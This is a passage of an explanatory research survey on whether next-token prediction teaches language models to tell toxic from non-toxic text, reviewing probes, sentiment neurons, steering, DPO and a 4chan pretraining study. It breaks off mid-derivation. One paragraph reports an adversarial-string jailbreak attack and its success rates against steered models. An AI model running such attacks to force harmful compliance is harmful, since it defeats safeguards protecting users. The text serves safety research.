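# Can next-token prediction alone separate toxic from non-toxic text?

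## What it means to separate toxic from non-toxic text

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers train the model by next-token prediction, which means running it over an enormous amount of existing text, much of it from the web, and adjusting it so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The web contains plenty of insults, slurs and harassment, and a model that has learned to continue web text can continue those too. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between toxic and non-toxic text a model learns from prediction alone, and about whether learning it helps keep the model's own writing non-toxic.

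### The prediction loss

Training needs a number that says how badly the model is doing. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that number is the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is a penalty at one position that is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ to make the total smaller.

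No term in this formula refers to toxicity. Suppose a forum post reads "you are a complete idiot" and the model is predicting the word after "complete". Raising the probability of "idiot" from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the loss by about 3.9. In a post where "stranger" comes next, raising its probability by the same amount cuts the loss equally. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) writes the same objective with the sign flipped, as a log-probability to maximise. To account for toxicity, it has to add a second function that scores each sentence.

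A model trained only to predict the next token may still learn something about toxicity. Civil threads and flame wars continue differently, so a good predictor might have to track which of the two it is reading. If it learns the distinction, it does so because the distinction helps it predict tokens.

### Toxic text and harmful content

Most of the research takes its idea of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition concerns manners and their effect on a conversation, whereas harmful content is text that helps someone do damage, whatever its tone. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark that tests chatbots against 12 categories of hazard.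 Hate is one of them, and others include violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and defamation. For non-violent crime, an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), covered responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" it but not responses that only describe it.

A news report can quote a slur without aiming it at anybody. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as the reporter does here, but software often misses the difference. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several classifiers on posts that repeat a hateful claim in order to rebut it. When they used Perspective's toxicity score as the detector, it classified 20% of these rebuttals as hate speech. A news report that quotes a slur runs the same risk of a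 high toxicity score, though it abuses no one and helps no one do harm.

A request for help with a crime can be polite. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer undetected with a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. Both are equally civil, so a moderator looking for rudeness would object to neither. A chatbot that gave the embezzler a clear, friendly plan would produce harmful content without writing a toxic sentence.

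An insult between friends can look toxic without being so. One person interviewed for *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) remarked that a friend called "bitch" would not be offended by it. A classifier that processes only the word has no information about the friendship. Hanu warns in *unbiased toxic roberta*, the documentation for the widely used open classifier Detoxify, that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that toxicity belongs to an exchange between particular people and can't be determined from the words alone.

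Toxic and unsafe text overlap, since hateful text is often both. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) call toxicity and unsafety "related, but distinct", which seems right. So an experiment on whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is only indirect evidence about whether it can tell toxic language from non-toxic language.

### Representing, stating and acting on the distinction

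The word "separate" is also ambiguous, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using it for different things.

A model may *represent* the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. As it reads, it computes numbers called activations, which may differ between the two kinds of text regularly enough that an observer could sort the texts from these numbers alone. It may also *state* the distinction by correctly answering whether a comment is toxic. Or it may *act on* the distinction when it writes, by giving toxic continuations a low probability. A model that can represent or state the distinction doesn't necessarily act on it.

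An experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, shows how they come apart. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed quantity of filtered web text plus varying amounts of material from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse on it. They then checked each of the abilities:

- To see what the models represented, they fitted simple classifiers to the activations. These sorted toxic from benign statements more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none, by about one percentage point on average.
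- To see what the models could state, they asked yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was toxic, after four worked examples. Performance improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose.
- To see how the models acted, they had them continue a standard set of sentence openings and scored the results from 0 to 100. The model with no 4chan data scored 31. The model with 10% scored 46, which is considerably more toxic.

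So the same data made the models better at recognising toxic text and worse at avoiding it. The models were small and the gain in their activations was slight, but the result still shows that we can't assume a model will avoid writing toxic text because it can recognise it.

### Training stages and measuring tools

A *base model* has had only the predictive training described above, called pretraining. It continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been tuned to behave as an assistant.

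*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further next-token prediction on a much smaller set of selected responses, called demonstrations. People may write these responses or choose them from a model's output. SFT changes the training text but not the form of the loss.

A *reward model* assigns a single score to a response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. People pick the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns to give that one the higher score.

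*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most versions add a KL penalty, which helps keep the model's output distribution close to where it started. Unlike SFT, RLHF trains the model on text it generated itself.

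*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model. For each pair of responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Standard DPO doesn't require the model to generate text during training, which makes it simpler to run than RLHF.

A *toxicity classifier* is a separate model trained on human labels to score how toxic a text is. The best known is Jigsaw's Perspective, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers often count 0.5 or higher as toxic. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the service without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of one standard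 dataset in which the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Detoxify, a classifier that anyone can download and run, remains available.

A *linear probe* is the classifier from the OLMo experiment. It takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, which it converts into a probability that the text is toxic. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, averaged one layer's activations over each response a model wrote, then fitted the weights $w$ and $b$ to labels from Detoxify. A probe that works well shows that the activations contain information about toxicity in a form that is easy to read, but not that the model uses that information when it writes.

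### The datasets

Three collections of text turn up again and again in this research.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tests how a model behaves when it completes sentences. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The model gets the first half and writes an ending, which Perspective scores. Because a model samples its words at random, they drew 25 endings per prompt. They reported the highest score among each prompt's 25 endings, averaged across prompts ("expected maximum toxicity"), and the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic ending. They also compared Perspective's ratings with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 passages by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That is decent for an automatic tool, but Perspective can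 still misjudge individual sentences.

ToxiGen is harder to classify by looking for offensive words. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs, so a reader has to work out what each statement implies about the group.

The Jigsaw datasets supply most of the human labels. The 2018 set contains Wikipedia comments, and the 2019 set, Civil Comments, contains nearly two million comments from online discussions. Up to ten annotators per comment chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released Civil Comments to check whether classifiers treat the mere mention of an identity,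 such as "gay" or "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity. Detoxify was trained on these comments, so anyone who measures toxicity with it relies indirectly on those annotators' judgments.

### The positions

Some hold that a model learns the distinction from prediction alone, because knowing whether a conversation is abusive helps it guess the next word. Opponents hold that the distinction comes from the people who label the examples, fit the probes or word the questions. Advocates of reward optimisation say a model will write safer text only once training scores its outputs and pushes it toward the better ones. Their critics answer that this kind of training hides toxicity without removing it, so the right prompt or a little further tuning can bring it back. Others think prediction is enough for safe writing too, provided somebody labels or selects the text first. People who build chat models have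 a narrower argument about whether demonstrations or rewards have more influence on the finished assistant's behaviour.

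## The view that prediction learns the distinction

The case for prediction is an argument from usefulness, and it has three steps:

1. Hostile and civil texts continue differently. An insult is more likely to come next in a flame war than in a thread about bread.
2. A model that works out which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the next token better.
3. Training pushes the model toward better prediction, so it tends to produce an internal representation of the difference, even if nobody has labelled any of the text.

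### How much there is to gain

Suppose half of all threads are hostile, and the next word is an insult with probability 0.20 in a hostile thread and 0.01 in a civil one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model predicts only whether the next word is an insult.

A model that ignores the kind of thread can do no better than the overall rate, which is (0.20 + 0.01)/2 = 0.105. Its average penalty per position is

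$$-0.105 \ln 0.105 - 0.895 \ln 0.895 \approx 0.336 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that knows the kind of thread forecasts 0.20 in hostile threads and 0.01 in civil ones. Its average penalty is about 0.500 in the hostile threads and 0.056 in the civil ones, which comes to 0.278 overall. So knowing the kind of thread saves about 0.058 nats per position, or 17% of the loss. Information theorists call this saving the mutual information between the kind of thread and the next word.

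Real threads don't come with a label, so the model has to infer the kind from the words so far. Suppose the first word is an insult. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the thread is hostile rises from 0.5 to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95. The probability that the next word is an insult then rises from 0.105 to about 0.19, assuming that, within each kind of thread, one word doesn't affect the next. To make forecasts like these, a model has to carry forward something equivalent to "this thread is probably hostile", which is the representation the argument predicts.

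The same arithmetic shows where the argument fails. If only one thread in a thousand is hostile, the saving falls to about 0.0004 nats per position, less than a hundredth of what it was, and a small model may use its limited capacity for something more common. If insults were equally frequent in both kinds of thread, the saving would be zero. It may be close to zero for contempt in polite language, which continues much like any other polite prose.

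There is also some evidence against the first step, at least over short distances. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two halves of the human-written sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity of the first half was almost uncorrelated with that of the second, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlation was higher, at 0.17 to 0.19, for threats, attacks on an identity and sexually explicit language. But Gehman and colleagues chose these sentences by their overall toxicity, so a sentence can get into the most toxic band because of one half alone. This could hide a link that exists in ordinary text. Half a sentence is also much shorter than a thread. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that hostility always predicts more hostility, but it doesn't refute the argument.

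### The sentiment neuron

The best-known precedent concerns sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. A recurrent network is an older design that reads text in order and updates a running state, which in this case had 4,096 units.

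Afterwards the researchers fitted simple classifiers to the network's state to see what it had retained about sentiment. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifiers used surprisingly few of the units, and that the researchers then found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%, so that one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

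The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network generated happy reviews, and at the negative extreme it generated complaints. The complaints sometimes included a cheerful sentence. The researchers suggested this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Radford and colleagues thought the sentiment feature probably appeared because sentiment helps a model predict the rest of a review, which is the argument from usefulness. They still called it an open question why the feature was so clean. OpenAI said it was "very surprised" and guessed that the effect was general to certain large networks that learn to predict the next step of their input.

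The feature was weaker outside product reviews. On a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, a classifier fitted to the network's state reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. This fits the argument, since the network had learned what was useful for predicting product reviews.

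Sentiment is a favourable case, though, because nearly every review expresses it and it affects most of the words. Most web pages contain no abuse, so it isn't obvious that next-token prediction would also learn to distinguish toxic text.

### What pretrained models encode about toxicity

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji found an early sign that next-token prediction might learn to separate toxic from non-toxic text in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021). They used a classifier to blank out the offending words in toxic comments one by one until each comment no longer counted as toxic. They then subtracted the language model's activations for the blanked comment from those for the original, which gave a direction from non-toxic to toxic. They did this for thousands of comments and extracted seven directions that captured most of what the differences had in common.

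They then deleted those seven directions from the activations and ran a toxicity classifier on what was left. It caught 14 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments, down from 867 before the deletion. Deleting the directions from Wikipedia had a similar effect on other text, where classifiers caught only 3 of 1,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments and 37 of 1,000 toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts.

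The transfer is striking, but the model was BERT, which learns to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. That task is similar to next-token prediction but not the same. The result also shows only that these classifiers depended on the seven directions, and BERT may have encoded toxicity elsewhere too. Wang and colleagues deliberately generated no text, so they didn't test whether the directions affect writing.

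*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes something closer to the sentiment neuron in two current models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. The researchers compared 2,000 toxic texts with 2,000 clean ones to find features that were selectively active on the toxic texts, and used between one and ten of these features as a detector. On English text, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed toxic texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.90. Like Radford's group, the researchers needed labels to find the right features, but the autoencoders had already learned those features without any information about toxicity.

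Waldis and colleagues conducted the broadest survey, studying more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. Each model generated 25 endings for each of about 22,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They recorded the activations at every layer and fitted linear probes to predict Perspective's scores for six attributes, including insult, profanity and threat. They measured how strongly a layer encodes toxicity by the correlation between the probe's predictions and Perspective's actual scores.

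In six pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this correlation reached 0.83 for the toxicity of the opening. It peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Before the model wrote anything, its activations for the opening also predicted how toxic its worst ending would be, with a correlation of up to 0.67.

The timing also fits the argument from usefulness. Waldis and colleagues examined six snapshots of OLMo taken during pretraining, before any assistant training. By 100,000 steps, the strength of OLMo's toxicity encoding and the toxicity of its own writing were both already close to their final levels.

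### Does a better representation make for safer writing?

Waldis and colleagues found that the kinds of toxicity models encoded most strongly were also the kinds they wrote most, with a correlation of up to 0.81. Profanity, for instance, is easier to read from the activations than threats are, and models produce more of it. But when they compared models with each other, those that retained more information about the toxicity of a text's opening while writing tended to write less toxic endings. For toxic openings, the correlation was −0.89.

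The second result may be weaker support for the prediction view than it appears, because the comparison mixes pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions. On toxic openings, the most toxic of 25 endings scored 0.62 on average for the pretrained models and 0.33 for the tuned ones, and the pretrained models barely differed from one another. The tuned models also encoded the opening's toxicity more strongly. Much of the −0.89 could therefore come from the tuning rather than from next-token prediction.

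To test for cause and effect, the researchers skipped layers 2 through 10 of the pretrained OLMo, one at a time. These layers encoded toxicity strongly. The toxicity of the worst ending rose by about 2 points out of 100 on average, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. For profanity, the rise reached 16 points. They concluded that information about the toxicity of the input helps a model write less toxic text.

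This is suggestive, but skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, including whatever it contributes to grammar and sense, and a generally damaged model might swear more too. Removing only the toxicity direction, and comparing that with removing an unrelated direction of the same size, would be more convincing. The test also covers only one model.

### More than a list of rude words?

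Early layers mostly deal with individual words, so the peak there suggests that prediction may teach a model which words are rude and not much else. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) supports this reading. It traces most of a toxicity probe's confidence to a handful of features in the earliest layers, some of which respond to particular derogatory terms. Waldis and colleagues likewise found that models encode threats, which depend on context, less strongly than toxicity that a single word can convey.

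A model that has learned only which words are rude can't separate toxic from non-toxic texts that use the same words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a similar test for harmful requests rather than toxic language. It uses XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt.

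AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so base models encode more than the presence of alarming words, at least on these questions.

The probes' advantage shrank on prompts from another source, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 against 0.640 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, and it probably applies to toxicity probes too, because a model can often predict the next word from the appearance of hostility alone.

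### Adding 4chan to the training data

If models learn to represent toxicity because doing so helps them predict text, a model should represent toxicity better when its training text contains more of it, since the representation then reduces loss more. The OLMo experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing this.

They began with a toy version that isolates the effect of rarity. Three simple random processes generated sequences from the same four symbols, which gave a small network twelve features to keep track of. Its internal state had only four dimensions, so the twelve directions had to overlap. The researchers defined the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other,

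$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length one in the direction of feature $i$. A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares a line with one of them. However the network arranges twelve directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more.

Li and colleagues then made one of the three processes rarer than the others, and its features were more entangled than the rest. As they gave it a larger share of the data, its entanglement fell toward the level of the common features, around 0.8. Entanglement matters for control because, if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the harmless feature.

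In the full experiment, the filtered web text came from a large collection called C4. The researchers raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in five-point steps, increasing the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models on each mixture. The added posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20%. Both scores are poor, since guessing among the four options gives 25%.

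To measure the representation, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each probe classified 8,960 ToxiGen statements as toxic or non-toxic using the head's activations at the last token. The gain from 25% 4chan data averaged about one percentage point across all the heads and was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.18. The more interesting change was an increase in the number of heads that reached high accuracy. Since ToxiGen contains almost no slurs, the gain can't easily be explained by the model learning more rude words.

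The model's own writing also became more toxic, on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues gave each model 3,000 prompts from each set, and with 10% 4chan data the toxicity score on ToxiGen rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. The argument from usefulness is consistent with a model that recognises toxicity better and also writes more of it, because a model that has recognised a hostile thread, as in the worked example above, should give an insult more probability.

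They then tried to reduce the toxicity with a prompt that asked for respectful output, SFT, DPO, and *steering*, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates. They steered the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate, at three strengths. To see how much each method reduced general ability, they measured prediction loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Method | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% 4chan |
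|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

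With every method, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained without it. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan data.

The steering results overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because the same steering strength raises its loss more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.61 means the model gives the correct next token only a little over half the probability it did before. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is still far ahead on ToxiGen, at 8 against 20, but the two are about level on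 RealToxicityPrompts, at 14 against 13.

The DPO result doesn't have this problem. The loss was nearly the same for both models (2.73 and 2.71), and toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 13 with 4chan data and 30 without. SFT hardly benefited from the 4chan data. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the cleaner representation of toxicity, which later training can use. That is plausible, but they didn't test it for DPO, for example by removing the direction and checking whether the advantage disappeared.

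They also ran an attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model.

### Toxicity or 4chan style?

The experiment's main weakness is that all the added toxic text came from one forum, 4chan, which has its own slang, obsessions and way of laying out posts. A model that learns to tell 4chan posts from C4 pages gets most of the predictive benefit without learning anything about toxicity, so what it represents as toxicity may partly be 4chan's style.

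A smaller test by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's toxicity direction can mix hostility with mentions of the groups it is aimed at. They fitted probes to comments from Jigsaw's 2018 dataset and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. The 4chan list contains "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are non-abusive words for people whom users of 4chan's politics board often abuse. The clean model's list has a similar problem, since it contains "Gay".

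However, the 4chan model did better on ToxiGen, which GPT-3 wrote in plain declarative sentences, so something evidently carried over from one style to another. But ToxiGen is about minority groups, a common topic on the same board, and this overlap may explain some of the improvement. A good follow-up would add civil 4chan posts to one model's training data and abuse from elsewhere to another's, then test which addition improves the probes.

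### A larger experiment

Models with a billion parameters and 20-odd billion training tokens are tiny by current standards. The closest study to a larger version is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model started on either safe web text or a mixture that included altered harmful text. In the altered text, harmful pages came with explanations of the danger or were rewritten as conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. In some versions, a special tag also marked the harmful passages. The researchers introduced the altered text at the start of training, 20% or 60% of the way through, or never.

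With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, as it complied most often when given the beginning of a harmful request. Probes separated safe from unsafe web pages most cleanly in the models trained on the altered material from the start, especially when that material included the tags. This agrees with Li and colleagues' view that a model represents bad text better if it was trained on some.

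This evidence supports the prediction view less than it first appears to. The training objective was next-token prediction, but another model had already judged which pages were harmful, and those pages had been rewritten or tagged, so the distinction was in the text before training began. The study also measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model can comply in polite, non-toxic language.

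The two experiments had different results for base models' output. Among the OLMo models, the version trained with no toxic data wrote the least toxic text, while in the larger experiment the version trained only on safe data gave the most dangerous completions. The experiments used different measures, which may explain some of this, but the training text probably matters more. Li and colleagues added raw abuse, which teaches a predictor to continue with abuse. Sam and colleagues added harmful material followed by a warning or a refusal, which teaches a predictor to continue in that way.

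## The view that the distinction comes from outside the predictor

A sceptic can accept nearly all the probing results and still deny that next-token prediction separates toxic from non-toxic text. In the OLMo experiment, Li and colleagues fitted their probes to labelled statements, and the Qwen-Scope researchers needed labelled texts to find the features that respond to toxicity. In both cases, someone had decided which texts were toxic before anyone looked inside the model. On this view, the distinction comes from people, who apply it to the model's detailed description of the text.

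The sceptic makes three claims. A predictor can't classify text as toxic or non-toxic without some outside information. Its classifications may depend mostly on alarming words or a familiar format rather than on toxicity. And people disagree about which texts are toxic, so there may be no single distinction for a predictor to learn.

### Four ways to get a verdict

A base model outputs probabilities for the next token, which don't by themselves classify text as toxic or non-toxic. Researchers have four main ways to turn these probabilities into a toxicity judgment, and each adds something from outside the predictor.

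| Method | What researchers do | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Fit a classifier to the model's activations | Labels, often thousands of them |
| Question | Ask whether a text is toxic and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | The word "toxic" or a definition, and a cut-off |
| Likelihood ratio | Compare a predictor trained on toxic text with one trained on civil text | Two sorted collections of text, and the share of comments that are toxic |
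| Endogenous reward | Treat the model's own probabilities as a measure of quality | The assumption that the training text was good |

The labels used to train a probe determine which direction in the activations it finds, among many others that may track topic, formality or length. They also determine which end of that direction counts as toxic. If someone swapped every label, fitting would return $-w$ and $-b$ instead of $w$ and $b$, and the new probe would match the swapped labels as well as the old probe matched the original ones.

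The standard still comes from outside the model under study when a machine does the labelling. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes designed to detect people using a model to hack, and the probes' labels come from a second language model acting as judge.

The best reply is that labels can select a distinction the model already computes, but they carry too little information to build this one from scratch. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the labels for the 8,960 ToxiGen statements in the OLMo experiment carried at most 8,960 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes. That might be enough to teach a classifier a short list of rude words, but it isn't nearly enough to teach it English, or what a sentence without any slurs implies about a minority group.

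### Asking the model

A question needs far fewer labels than a probe. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether language models could recognise undesirable text when asked, an ability they called self-diagnosis. They gave the model a sentence in quotation marks, such as "I'm going to hunt you down!", followed by the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" They then compared the probabilities of two possible next words:

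$$P(\text{threat} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the estimate is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6. Dividing by the sum matters because a base model may spread most of its probability over words that don't answer the question.

The researchers tested six attributes that Perspective API scores, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each one, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring sentences from a collection of text generated by GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores.

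A larger model, T5, reached 87.3%, but like BERT it learned by filling in blanks, so its score isn't evidence about next-token prediction.

On toxicity alone, the largest GPT-2 model's scores correlated at 0.64 with Perspective's. Schick and colleagues compare this with a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective and human annotators on a small sample from earlier work. The similar figures don't show that GPT-2 judged toxicity as well as people did, because two sets of scores can each correlate at about 0.65 with a third and still differ a lot from each other. Choosing the most and least toxic sentences also tends to raise a correlation, because it leaves out the borderline cases.

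The researchers added a description of each attribute, which for toxicity was close to Perspective's own definition. They also used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the cut-off between yes and no, although the correlations don't depend on a cut-off. When they removed the description and asked only about "toxic language", the smaller models fell to chance, but the larger ones still did reasonably well, evidently because they had learned from ordinary text roughly what people mean by "toxic".

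Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse, although rewording the question mostly had little effect. A model may therefore fail to answer only because the researcher asked in an unhelpful way.

The word "toxic" is still outside information, as the sceptic argues, because someone had to choose to ask about toxicity rather than spelling. But this contributes much less than the sceptic's argument first suggests, because that person only chose the distinction and did not sort the text by it.

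### Comparing two predictors

Suppose a developer trains one predictor on toxic comments and another on civil comments. For a new comment $x$, each model multiplies its token probabilities together to get a probability for the whole comment. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the comment is toxic:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x)}{P(\text{civil} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{tox}}(x)}{p_{\text{civ}}(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{civil})}.$$

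Suppose the toxic model gives a comment a log-probability of −42 and the civil model gives it −45. The comment is then $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely under the toxic model. The probability that it is toxic also depends on how common toxic comments are. If 1% of comments are toxic, the ratio raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. If half of all comments are toxic, the same ratio gives a probability of about 95%.

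The developer added the sorting of the training text and the figure of 1%. Neither is part of the ratio itself, and a mistake in either changes the verdict. If all the toxic comments came from one forum, for example, the ratio would partly measure that forum's style, the same problem as with the 4chan data.

Small modelling errors also add up. In a 15-token comment, a total log-probability difference of 3 averages only 0.2 per token. If the civil model is slightly worse at predicting slang, a friendly comment full of slang could show that difference.

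A single predictor trained on the unsorted mixture doesn't provide this ratio. If its training text is 1% toxic and it predicts perfectly, it gives the comment a probability of

$$0.01 \times e^{-42} + 0.99 \times e^{-45} \approx e^{-44.8}.$$

The toxic part makes up 17% of this total, the same answer as before. But the predictor outputs only the total, which can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. One split might separate toxic from civil comments, another sports from politics, and both could add up to exactly the same predictions.

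This is the sceptic's best mathematical argument. It shows that the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts don't identify which division of the text people care about, though the model may still represent that division internally. A good predictor may well track hostility, topic and much else, but someone still has to specify which one to read out.

### A reward inside the predictor?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that nobody needs to add a standard of quality, because any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call it the *endogenous reward*. (These are different researchers from the group that ran the OLMo experiment.)

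The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning involves finding behaviour that earns a given reward. If each token counts as an action, the training text is a record of experts choosing actions.

The derivation goes as follows:

1. One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future reward from choosing token $a$ after the text $s$.
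2. When written out, the objective for finding $Q$ is the same as the objective for next-token prediction. The model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, therefore already solve the problem.
3. Working backwards from $Q$ gives a reward for each token, $r(s,a) = \alpha \log p(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$. Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $V$ is a value computed from the logits, and $\alpha$ is a constant.
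4. Over a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, all the $V$ terms cancel except the first:

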